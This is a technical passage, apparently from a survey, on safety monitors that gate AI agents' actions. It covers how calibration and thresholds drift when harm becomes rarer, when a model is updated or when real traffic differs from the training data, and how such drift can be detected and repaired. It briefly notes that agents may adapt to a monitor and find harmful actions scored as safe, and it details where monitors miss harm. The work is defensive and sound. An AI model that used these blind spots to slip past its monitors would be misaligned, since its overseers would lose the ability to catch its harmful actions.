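Calibration depends on both the monitor and the cases it scores, so a monitor can lose calibration without changing. If harmful actions become rarer, a score of 0.30 may no longer mean a 30% risk. Harmless actions can change too, for example when a company's engineers adopt a new deployment tool whose commands look dangerous. A monitor that reads another model's internal activations can receive different numbers for the same prompt after the developer updates that model. Agents may also adapt to a monitor and find harmful actions that it scores as safe.

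### When harm is rarer than in the training data

A random sample of real actions contains few harmful ones, so builders often train and test monitors on data that is about half harmful, like the set Hu used to compare guard models. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on such data and gives an action a score of 0.5. Actions with these features are then equally common among the harmful and harmless examples, so the features are no evidence either way. If only 1% of actions in deployment are harmful, this action's true risk is 1%.

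Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general correction. Let s be the raw score, π₀ the share of harmful cases in the training data and π the share in use. In terms of odds, the corrected risk p is

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

With π₀ = 0.5 and π = 0.01, the correction divides the odds by 99. A gate meant to block when the risk exceeds 0.05 (odds of 1 to 19) should therefore block only when the raw odds exceed 99/19, which is a raw score of about 0.84.

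The table applies this to a monitor with three possible scores, all calibrated on data in which half the actions were harmful. The monitor then scores 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Raw score | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7,128 | 8 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 1,980 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 792 | 72 | 8.3% |

If the gate compares the raw scores with 0.05, it blocks everything. With the usual losses of 1 and 19, the total loss is 9,900, about five times the 1,900 from having no monitor. With corrected scores, the gate blocks only the last group, and the total loss is 1,324.

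A builder who ignored probabilities and tuned the threshold directly on the half-harmful data would have made the same mistake. Blocking everything minimizes the average loss on that data, because even the lowest-scoring group is 10% harmful, so the tuned threshold would also block everything in deployment.

The correction holds only if harmful and harmless actions each look the same in use as they did in training, and only their proportions differ. Saerens and colleagues point out that this assumption is reasonable when people choose training examples by label alone, as in a medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Safety datasets often break it, since the harmful examples may be attacks that researchers wrote and the harmless ones may come from a different source.

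Suppose force-pushes to a repository make up 40% of the harmful training examples and 4% of the harmless ones. A monitor calibrated on half-harmful data scores a force-push at 0.91. If only 1% of actions are harmful, correcting for that rate lowers the estimated risk to 9.2%. But if this team's engineers force-push routinely, so that force-pushes make up 12% of harmless actions, the true risk is 3.3%. The corrected gate then blocks every force-push when it should allow them.

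Often nobody knows the new share of harmful actions. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases. They start with the training share as their estimate, use it to correct every score, take the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. They tested this with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes of artificial data. When the true share of one class fell to 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%. Correcting the scores with the estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share. Their test for whether the share had changed was correct in all ten runs at each of nine shares, including 50%, where nothing had changed.

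Overestimating the base rate by 4.7 percentage points does little damage when the true rate is 10%, but when the true rate is 1%, a gate using an estimate of 5.7% would block actions with a risk of only about 0.9%. The method also needs reasonably accurate probabilities for the training conditions, so builders have a reason to calibrate a monitor even if they expect its base rate to be wrong.

### When an update moves the scores

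A change in the base rate alone does not affect a gate's false-positive and false-negative rates, only which threshold is best. An update to the underlying model can change the error rates themselves, for example because a linear probe then receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how model updates affect probes that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They set each probe's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same prompts through a later version of the model without adjusting the probe or its threshold. The updates were ordinary public releases of models with up to 9 billion parameters. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 main tests and fell by more than half in one. The table shows five of these tests.

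| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
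| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratios are averages over many random splits of the harmless prompts, so the ratio for this row isn't exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.) But the AUROC fell by 0.0058, and none of the 18 AUROCs changed by more than that. A published rule that flags a probe as stale when its AUROC drops by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 flagged none of them.

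AUROC doesn't detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, and scores can cross a threshold without changing order. If harmless prompts have bell-shaped scores, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same but the threshold flags 15%. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim registered predictions in advance for 63 tests. The changes in mean and spread together accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, while the change in mean alone did so in 73%.

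These thresholds came from a target false-positive rate, not from probabilities, so their failure isn't evidence against calibration in particular. A calibrated probe would have the same problem. If an update adds 1 to the log-odds the probe gives every prompt, a prompt with a true risk of 2% gets a score of 5.3%, and a gate with a 5% threshold starts blocking it. A threshold tuned to minimize losses from errors would be off by the same amount.

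Whether the drift hurts the operator depends on how common harmful prompts are. If 1% of prompts are harmful, and the losses are the usual 1 for a false alarm and 19 for a miss, the Mistral probe's loss per 1,000 prompts rises from about 125 to 189. Flagging nothing would lose 190, so after the update the probe is barely better than no probe. But if more than about 1.8% of prompts are harmful, the drifted probe does better than the original, because it catches twice as many of them. The original target, a 1% false-positive rate, was set without considering the losses.

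The size of the problem in ordinary use is uncertain. Eight of the ten large rises came from nine tests that started from a base model and mostly compared it with its instruction-tuned version. Those tests gave both models plain text, without the chat formatting meant for the instruction-tuned version. The other nine tests mostly compared successive instruction-tuned models with their proper formatting. In those, the rate doubled in two tests and fell sharply in one, and it barely changed in most of the later training steps. Since the type of update and the formatting changed together, Shire and Kim can't tell which caused the difference.

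They also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves on different datasets. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful. They did only one training run per dataset.

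### Repairing the threshold after an update

The repair is simple if the operator has kept the harmless prompts that set the original threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 of them through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1%. In nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it didn't always restore detection. The Mistral probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% with the new threshold, which gives a loss of about 133 per 1,000 prompts at the same base rate.

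A new threshold doesn't turn the scores back into probabilities, because an operator can't tell from harmless prompts alone what share of the prompts with a given score are harmful. Shire and Kim cite another 2026 paper that found no remapping based only on unlabelled scores can be calibrated after every possible update. An operator with one false-positive target can recover from an update without new labels, but one who uses calibrated probabilities to set a different threshold for each kind of action may therefore need to label cases again.

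Using live traffic for the repair is riskier. One method keeps the flagged share of traffic constant across the update, which works if the share of harmful prompts is constant too. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the method adjusted for the extra harmful prompts as if scores in general had risen. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. Another method rescaled the activations to match live traffic. Its false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times the target because the probes were trained on data that was half harmful, while the traffic was 99% harmless.

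Shire and Kim decide whether a probe needs repair by comparing the mean and spread of the stored harmless prompts' scores before and after the update, and using a bell curve to estimate the new false-positive rate. They flag the probe if the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved. They tested this check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, and counted a probe as damaged if its actual false-positive rate had changed that much.

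| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Any significant change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

Counting how many stored prompts exceed the old threshold works about as well as the bell-curve estimate and is easier to explain. It still makes mistakes, because only about ten of 1,000 prompts should exceed the threshold, and the count can vary by several through chance.

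### When harmless traffic looks different

Stored prompts are useful for setting thresholds only while they resemble what people send. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the prompts from the ToxicChat collection, depending on the chat model it was reading. On the WildChat collection, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5% of the prompts.

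The thresholds were set on only 200 prompts, so some error was likely, but chance alone would rarely have pushed the false-positive rate above about 9%, and most of the results were higher. Setting MTK's threshold on 200 ToxicChat prompts also gave a lower false-positive rate on real traffic. The original thresholds were too low because the curated prompts had lower scores than real ones.

The curated threshold also made detection look better than it was. With that threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreaks across 12 attack types on Llama 2, but it also flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was 5.4% and average detection fell to 57%. For one attack type, detection jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A slight drift in the scores could therefore determine whether the detector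 caught nearly all attacks of that type or very few.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reports an even lower false-positive rate on test data, which also failed to hold under new conditions. The paper tests a guardrail that compares an AI agent's reply with the records the agent has read, to catch malicious instructions that the agent is copying to other agents. Xiao set the threshold using 192 legitimate email replies from each of two models, and the guardrail raised no alerts on any of them. On legitimate replies to new kinds of request, with source records in a new format, it raised alerts on 15 of 192 for GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

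The original test was weaker than it looked because its 192 replies came from only 24 request templates, and replies to the same template tend to resemble each other. Zero alerts in 192 independent replies would put the false-positive rate below about 1.6%, but zero in 24 is consistent with a rate as high as 12%. Even so, 69 in 192 is well above that limit. The study can't separate the effect of new requests from that of new formats. The stricter threshold had already made the guardrail nearly useless, since it caught only one of 19 harmful replies, while the default caught 11.

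The base-rate correction can't repair either failure because it assumes that harmless inputs stay the same, and they changed. A recalibration map fitted to the wrong data has the same weakness, which may explain the temperature-scaled monitor's weaker results on ALFWorld. Thresholds with statistical guarantees also depend on calibration data that resembles the cases in use.

### Noticing a change from the scores alone

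Labels for real actions arrive late, if at all, but the scores are available immediately. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests an alarm that compares a safety classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set. The alarm uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which compares the share of each set below every possible threshold and takes the largest difference. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 and only 60% of the latest ones are, the statistic is at least 0.30.

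Leong ran four classifiers on streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm took an average of about 40 prompts to react. False-alarm rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

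These figures show that the alarm detects changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered it. An operator who sees scores rise can't tell from the alarm whether harm has become more common or harmless actions have started to look suspicious. The gate should block at a lower raw score if harm is more common, but at a higher one if harmless actions are scoring higher.

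Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mix that included general chat, code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Small changes are harder to detect. In a simulation with one classifier, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarm caught a sustained change at least 80% of the time only if the change affected at least 20% of traffic. An increase in harmful actions from 1% to 4% would probably go unnoticed, even though it should lower the raw cut-off from 0.84 to 0.56 for a monitor calibrated on half-harmful data. An alarm that adds up small deviations over time detected a 4% change after about 930 prompts. Its reliability on mixed traffic is unclear, because its false-alarm rate was nearly 7% in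 one run and 100% in another.

A few labels would help separate these cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that methods without labels need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration to limit false alarms, and that these assumptions are hard to check. Applying such a method to a monitor would mean relying on the monitor's probabilities to check whether those probabilities are still right.

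Their method has a second model label a large sample of cases and uses a small set of true labels to correct for its errors. Suppose the average loss over 10,000 actions is 0.010 according to the second model's labels. On 200 other actions that people have labelled, the average loss is 0.015 according to the model's labels and 0.025 according to the true labels. The method adds the difference to the first figure, giving an estimated loss of 0.020. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the average loss since deployment exceeds an upper confidence limit on the original loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, however bad the second model's labels are.

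That guarantee doesn't cover real changes that the method misses or finds late. To measure how many harmful actions a safety gate misses, people would have to label a random sample that includes allowed actions, because the missed ones are all among them. If 1% of actions are harmful, a sample of 500 would include about five harmful ones. A gate that misses 17% of harmful actions would allow about one of the five, and a gate that misses 34% would allow about two. An operator would need many more labels, or a second model that agrees closely with people about harm, to tell the two gates apart.

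## How decision-trained monitors fail when conditions change

A monitor trained on the losses from decisions has the same problems with rarer harms and model updates as one trained to give probabilities. It also has a weakness of its own, because training rewards it only for distinctions that affected decisions under the losses and options at the time. It may never learn other distinctions that matter later.

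### When a missed harm becomes more costly

In the earlier straight-line example, with costs of 1 and 19, the decision-trained line made the right decision for all three groups of actions, while the least-squares line needlessly blocked the middle group. Suppose the operator raises the cost of a missed harm from 19 to 59 because the agent has started working on customers' data. The threshold falls to 1/60, or about 0.017, so the gate should now block the middle group too.

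| True risk | Best decision now | Decision-trained line | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Allow | −0.4 (allow) | −0.085 (allow) |
| 0.02 | Block | −0.1 (allow) | 0.21 (block) |
| 0.60 | Block | 0.2 (block) | 0.505 (block) |
| Cost per action | 0.657 | 0.723 | 0.657 |

The decision-trained line is now the worse of the two, but it would keep its advantage at any missed-harm cost up to 49, where the best decisions stay the same. The least-squares line also does better partly by luck, since it scores the middle group at about ten times its true risk. If a missed harm cost 199, the gate should block everything, which would cost 0.79 per action. Both lines would still allow the safest group, which would raise the cost to 2.12 with the decision-trained line and 1.12 with the least-squares line.

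A lower threshold can repair the decision-trained line after the rise to 59, because its three scores are in the right order. Any threshold between −0.4 and −0.1 works, but a/(a + b) is never negative, so the operator needs labelled cases to find one. A more flexible monitor could be harder to repair. If it were ideally trained on the cost-weighted hinge loss, it would give the first two groups the same output, because the old gate should allow both. No threshold could then separate them, so the builder would have to retrain the monitor.

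Sometimes a decision-trained monitor ranks actions by risk in the wrong order. In the earlier example of file deletions and web requests, it treated targets inside the company's network as safer. For deletions this was backwards (the risk was 90% inside and 50% outside), but it did no harm while the gate blocked all deletions. Suppose the company now backs up its files, so that missing a harmful deletion is only half as bad as a needless block. The threshold for deletions rises to 2/3, and the gate should allow the outside ones and block the inside ones, for an average decision loss of 0.175. The logistic regression trained on log loss does this without any adjustment, because it scores outside deletions at 0.572 and inside ones at 0.828. With the decision-trained monitor, no threshold does better than blocking both, for an average decision loss of 0.30.

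### New routes and new limits

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, show what training on decisions leaves out in problems where the best decision varies smoothly with the predictions. The gradient of squared error is proportional to the prediction error, ĉ − c. They prove that the gradient of the decision loss is P(ĉ − c), where P rescales the error and removes the part that can't change the decision while the same constraints bind.

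Suppose an investor must split all their money between two similar assets, and a model overestimates one return by 3 points and the other by 5. The shared error of 4 points doesn't affect how the investor should split the money, so P removes it and training corrects only the remaining −1 and +1. If the investor can later hold cash as well, the size of the returns matters, and the model still overestimates both by about 4 points.

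Lee and colleagues built a training method, PEAR, on this result and compared it with squared error and several other decision-focused methods. They then changed the constraints without retraining the models. In one test, a linear model predicted the costs of 40 roads in a grid, and a solver found the cheapest route from the top left corner to the bottom right. Once the model was trained, they asked for routes between the other two corners instead. The table gives regret as a percentage of the cheapest possible cost, for road costs that a straight line fits well and for costs that it fits badly.

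| Training method | Good fit, original route | Good fit, new route | Bad fit, original route | Bad fit, new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14% | 0.14% | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| PEAR | 0.10% | 0.32% | 4.2% | 21.4% |
| SPO+ | 0.12% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| PFYL (adds random noise) | 0.18% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.3% |
| DBB (estimates slopes by re-solving) | 0.51% | 3.6% | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| LAVA (compares neighbouring solutions) | 0.10% | 16.8% | 6.2% | 123.4% |

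The well-fitted case is more worrying for a builder because all six methods were nearly perfect on the original route, so testing them there would not have revealed the problem. After the change, SPO+'s regret rose to nearly 80 times its earlier level, while squared error was unaffected.

In the badly fitted case, squared error had the highest regret before the change and the lowest after it. Compared with squared error, SPO+ had about 11 percentage points less regret on the original route and about 29 points more on the new one. SPO+ would therefore be the better choice of the two if fewer than roughly 27% of trips used the new route.

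Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-focused methods memorized good paths without learning what each road costs. Suppose, for example, that a model overestimates every road into an intersection by 5 and underestimates every road out by 5. The errors cancel for any route passing through, so they never affect a decision. The original routes run right and down, so they enter the intersection from the left or from above, and the model overestimates both of those roads. The new routes run right and up, so a route can enter from the left and leave by the road above, which makes its estimated total 10 too high.

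The second test was a knapsack problem, in which a solver picks the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The models were trained with room for half the total weight. When Lee and colleagues cut the capacity to 30%, most decision-focused methods still did better than squared error in the case where the linear model fitted badly. SPO+, for example, had a regret of 2.0%, compared with 4.3% for squared error. When they raised the capacity to 90%, every decision-focused method except PEAR did worse than squared error, however well the linear model fitted. The choice depends on items of middling value when there is room for half the weight, but on the least valuable items when there is room for 90%, and the original training did little to teach the models to tell those apart.

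The third test used real share prices. It took models trained for an investor who could only buy shares and applied them to one who could also bet against shares. After the change, the models trained on squared error again had the lowest regret, at 120% to 138% depending on how large the bets could be, compared with 124% to 168% for the decision-focused methods. But all the models had regrets of at least 85% even before the change, so this test mostly compares poor forecasts with one another.

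Squared error was therefore the most robust method in two of the three tests, and PEAR was the most robust in the knapsack test. Some of PEAR's robustness may come from a feature that isn't purely decision-focused. In the route and knapsack problems, PEAR adds back a small amount of the error that P removes. Lee and colleagues didn't test PEAR without this feature under the changed constraints. In the well-fitted route problem, PEAR's predicted road costs were much closer to the true costs than those of the other decision-focused methods.

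*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) suggests a link between fragile decisions and inaccurate predictions. Farhat made small changes, chosen to do the most damage, to the inputs of models trained with ten decision-focused methods. In the portfolio and map problems, where predictions were close to the true values, the models held up well. In a knapsack problem, where predictions were far off, the models that had made the best decisions were the most vulnerable to attacks aimed at the decision. The pattern covers only three problems, and Farhat did not run a controlled test of whether inaccurate predictions caused the fragility.

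### What could change for a gate

None of these experiments involved a monitor for an AI agent, so applying their results to one is an inference. The closest parallel in monitoring is a change in the cost of harm. Changing the size of the knapsack moves the cutoff between items worth taking and items worth leaving, much as a new cost ratio moves a gate's threshold. The knapsack results therefore support the earlier concern that a monitor trained on decisions at a threshold of 0.05 could do badly at 0.001.

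A new fallback action changes the available options, as the right to bet against shares did for the investor. Suppose a gate has always sent a reviewer the ten actions it scores as most dangerous each day. If every score is 0.2 too high, the list stays the same, so training on the quality of the list can't correct the error. But if the operator hires more reviewers and asks to see everything above 5%, the error will send them every action.

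Replacing the stronger model that takes over failing tasks has a similar effect. A monitor that predicts separately whether continuing will succeed and whether handing off will succeed needs new data only for the handoff prediction, while one trained only to output the best action has to relearn when to continue and when to hand off.

With new tools, as with the new route, features the monitor has already learned feed into different decisions. Whether a target is inside the network, for example, may matter differently for deletions than for a new payment tool. But new tools also bring actions unlike any in the training data. Lee and colleagues didn't test this because they kept the process that generated the costs the same.

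### Training for the worst case

Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, studied this other kind of change, in which the cases differ but the costs and options stay the same. Their models predict how much text a language-model service will process, so that the operator can reserve computing capacity. Too little capacity degrades the service, and too much wastes energy. They trained the models on 2023 conversation records from Microsoft's Azure service, then tested them on later conversations and on requests for help with code.

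Ordinary decision-focused learning minimizes average cost on the training data. The *distributionally robust* version minimizes

max over P in B of E_P[cost of the decision],

where B is a set of distributions within some distance of the training data. The builder trains against the worst distribution in the set, hoping that the real change will be no worse.

The choice of distance determines which changes the training can prepare for. With Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the worst case can only reweight existing examples, so it can't introduce a kind of request that the data lacks. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points would have to move to turn one distribution into another, allows new examples but can make training overly cautious.

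3D-Learning uses a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for producing images. Wen and colleagues first train it to imitate the data, then adjust it to produce examples on which the predictor makes poor decisions, with a penalty for examples that look unrealistic. They then train the predictor on those examples and repeat the process. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible performance.

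| Test data | Wasserstein distance from training data | Ordinary decision-focused | Robust, KL | Robust, Wasserstein | 3D-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 2023 | 0.0001 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Conversations, 2024 | 0.096 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Code, 2024 | 0.101 | 61.0% | 45.6% | 62.7% | 27.8% |
| Code, 2023 | 0.146 | 39.9% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Average of seven test sets | | 36.3% | 26.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |

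3D-Learning reduced average regret by more than half, but its regret was still over four times as high on code as on 2023 conversations. Training took 4,900 seconds and 6.8 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 2,100 seconds and less than 35 MB for the ordinary method.

Most of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on training for decisions. When Wen and colleagues kept the generated examples but trained the predictor on squared error, its decisions were only 6.1% worse on average, and slightly better on three of the seven test sets, including the one farthest from the training data. Every method in the table trains on decisions, so we can't tell from it whether ordinary squared-error training would have suffered as much from the change to code.

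Some theory supports robust training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) bounds the error in a changed environment and shows that the terms caused by the shift are more favorable for robust methods than for ordinary training. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) proves that robust decision rules can be learned faster than the usual 1/√n rate when few cases are close calls. Hu and colleagues had already proved a similar result for settings without a shift.

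The builder still has to choose the size of the set B. A set that is too small keeps the predictor tied to the training data, and one that is too large prepares it for cases that will never occur. Wen and colleagues picked the size that worked best on average across their validation sets, but an operator preparing for an unknown change can't do that. This kind of robust training also keeps the costs and options fixed, so a monitor trained against the worst mix of actions at a missed-harm cost of 19 won't necessarily work well at a cost of 59.

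### Changes that leave decisions alone

Supporters of decision-focused learning can answer that many changes don't affect which decision is best, and that a method focused on prediction wastes effort on them. Liu returns to the driver choosing between two routes, where the better one depends on whether x is above or below 1. Below 1, the second route already costs more. If its cost rises by another 5 there, standard measures show a large shift in the data, but the driver should still make the same choices.

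Retraining on the new data could even make a least-squares model worse. If trips are spread evenly over x, the fitted line tilts to follow the increase, and the point where the model switches routes moves farther from the correct value, x = 1.

The same is true of a gate with a threshold of 0.05. If the risk of one kind of command rises from 60% to 95%, the gate should block it both before and after, but if the risk of another rises from 4% to 6%, the gate should start blocking it. Wen and colleagues' results also show that a standard distance measure can be a poor guide to decisions. Conversations and code from 2024 were about equally far from the training data, at 0.096 and 0.101, but the ordinary decision-focused model had a regret of 10% on one and 61% on the other.

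*Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026), by Suhan Liu and Mo Liu, proposes a measure of shift that counts only the effect on decisions. It pairs each old case with a new one and calculates the extra loss from applying the old case's best decision to the new case instead of the new case's own best decision. The measure is the lowest average extra loss that any pairing gives. Suppose a gate's loss is 1 for a needless block and 19 for a miss. A pair that goes from 60% risk to 95% adds no extra loss, and one that goes from 4% to 6% adds 0.20. A rise from 1% to 60% adds 11, while a fall from 60% to 1% adds only 0.8, because a needless block causes less loss than a miss.

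Using the most favorable pairing can hide serious changes. Suppose two equally common kinds of command have risks of 1% and 60%, and the risks swap. The overall distribution of risks stays the same, so the measure is zero, but a gate that keeps its old decisions loses an extra 5.9 per action. Liu also describes a pessimistic version that uses the least favorable pairing, which would give 5.9 here. An operator who knows which old and new cases correspond can calculate the loss directly.

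The same idea applies to stress tests before deployment. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, used US census data to model decisions about who should receive a limited benefit. They searched separately for the population change that would most reduce a model's accuracy and the one that would most damage its decisions. In one income-prediction task, the population worst for accuracy produced, on average, only 14% of the decision loss produced by the population worst for decisions.

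A stress test based on accuracy could easily pick the wrong traffic for a gate. It would fill the traffic with commands that have a 50% risk, which are the hardest to classify even though blocking them is clearly right. It would miss the danger from commands with a risk near 5%. Calling all of those harmless is about 95% accurate, but small errors in their scores change the decision. A decision-based stress test, however, depends on which options its designer included and how bad they rated each outcome. Ren and colleagues found that the worst population for one allocation rule was often not the worst for another.

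### Testing whether the old decision is still good enough

After deployment, an operator needs to know when a change justifies a new decision. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes a test for this called RADAR. It splits recent data in two, using one half to find the best new decision and the other to estimate how much that decision would save, because a decision tends to look better than it is on the data used to choose it. RADAR raises an alarm if the saving exceeds a chosen tolerance by more than chance would explain. If nobody has stated the costs behind the original decision, RADAR first infers them from that decision.

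In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues used pictures of clothes, shoes and accessories to represent demand for shelf space. A harmless change altered the kinds of clothing shown but kept each group's share the same. A harmful change altered the shares but was designed to have little effect on the total cost of the old allocation. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 runs with a strong change.

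| Change | RADAR | Test for any change in the data | Test for a change in the average image | Test for a change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 6% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmful | 68% | 66% | 14% | 4% |

RADAR was the only test that ignored most harmless changes and caught most harmful ones. It still missed about a third of the harmful changes at this strength, and 86% when they were a third as strong. Zheng and colleagues warn that the absence of an alarm is inconclusive.

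They also applied RADAR to the patrol zones that Atlanta's police used from 2011 to 2019. A test for any change in the data raised an alarm every time they ran it. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, almost three years before the city adopted new zones that reduced workload imbalance by 43%. The improvement shows that a better plan existed by 2019, but it can't confirm that June 2016 was the right time for an alarm.

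Such a test on a safety gate would require labels, because the operator must know which actions were harmful to calculate the saving from a different decision. The number of labels needed depends on the size of that saving. Suppose the gate allows a kind of command whose risk has risen from 4% to 6%. Blocking it would save 0.20 per action on average, but the saving on any single action is either 19 or −1. The operator would need about 3,500 labelled commands of that kind just to measure the saving well enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the risk had risen to 60%, a handful would be enough.

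## Methods that combine probabilities with decision costs

A builder can combine accurate probabilities with training on decisions. Several methods start with a monitor trained to predict well and account for the decision in a later step, which is usually easier to repeat than the original training. That step can set the threshold, keep adjusting it during use, or make small corrections to the scores.

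### Choosing a threshold to limit an error rate

An operator may not know how much worse a missed harm is than a needless block, but may still be able to say what share of harmful actions the gate can afford to miss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to turn such a limit into a threshold. Take n labelled harmful actions, and let Lᵢ(t) be 1 if the gate would allow action i at threshold t and 0 if it would block it. The method picks the highest threshold for which

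[L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable false-negative rate. The extra 1 counts the next harmful action as a miss before anyone has seen it.

With 999 labelled harmful actions and a 1% limit on misses, the gate may miss at most nine, because counting the next harmful action as a tenth miss gives (9 + 1)/1,000 = 0.01. If the new action comes from the same source as the labelled ones, each of the 1,000 was equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of missing it is at most 1%.

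This works even if the scores aren't probabilities, so errors in a monitor's probabilities near 0.05 don't invalidate the guarantee. This addresses one of the main complaints about calibrated monitors. An operator who changes the limit can find the new threshold from the same labelled cases, without retraining.

The extra 1 matters most when harmful examples are scarce. With fewer than 99 of them, even zero misses can't satisfy a 1% limit, so the gate has to block everything. With the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test set, the lowest achievable limit would be 1/53, or 1.9%.

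The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 999 actions the operator might have collected. If no scores tie, about 46% of those sets would lead to a threshold with a true miss rate above 1%, though rarely above 1.7%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% can let through only four of the 999. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives log δ / log(1 − α) as the minimum number of cases needed to keep the miss rate below a limit α with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is 59 cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

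### One threshold against more complex monitors

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used the method to catch bad answers while a language model was still writing them. A second model scored the answer's safety after each step, and the monitor raised an alarm the first time the score fell below a fixed threshold. They compared this with e-valuators, monitors that train a separate model for each step and weigh the accumulated evidence. All the monitors used the same scores and calibration data, and all were set to limit false alarms instead of misses.

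On math problems, the e-valuators caught somewhat more wrong answers than the single threshold, but much later. The single threshold caught them after about half the steps. One version of the e-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm limit in some tests. On FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless chatbot replies, the single threshold caught the largest number of harmful replies, while an e-valuator did best on conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers.

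The choice of score mattered more than the choice of monitor. The monitors caught nearly every harmful reply on FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but less than 80% on the provoked conversations, where the scores came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model. In one of the math tests, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model with the writing model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%. Neither recalibration nor a guaranteed threshold can make up for a monitor that ranks cases badly.

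### What an error limit leaves out

Meeting an error limit can cost more than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example of a monitor with three possible scores, eight of the 100 harmful actions had the lowest score, so the monitor would have to block everything to miss no more than 1% of harmful actions, at a total cost of 9,900. The threshold based on costs of 1 and 19 misses 28% of harmful actions, but its total cost is 1,324.

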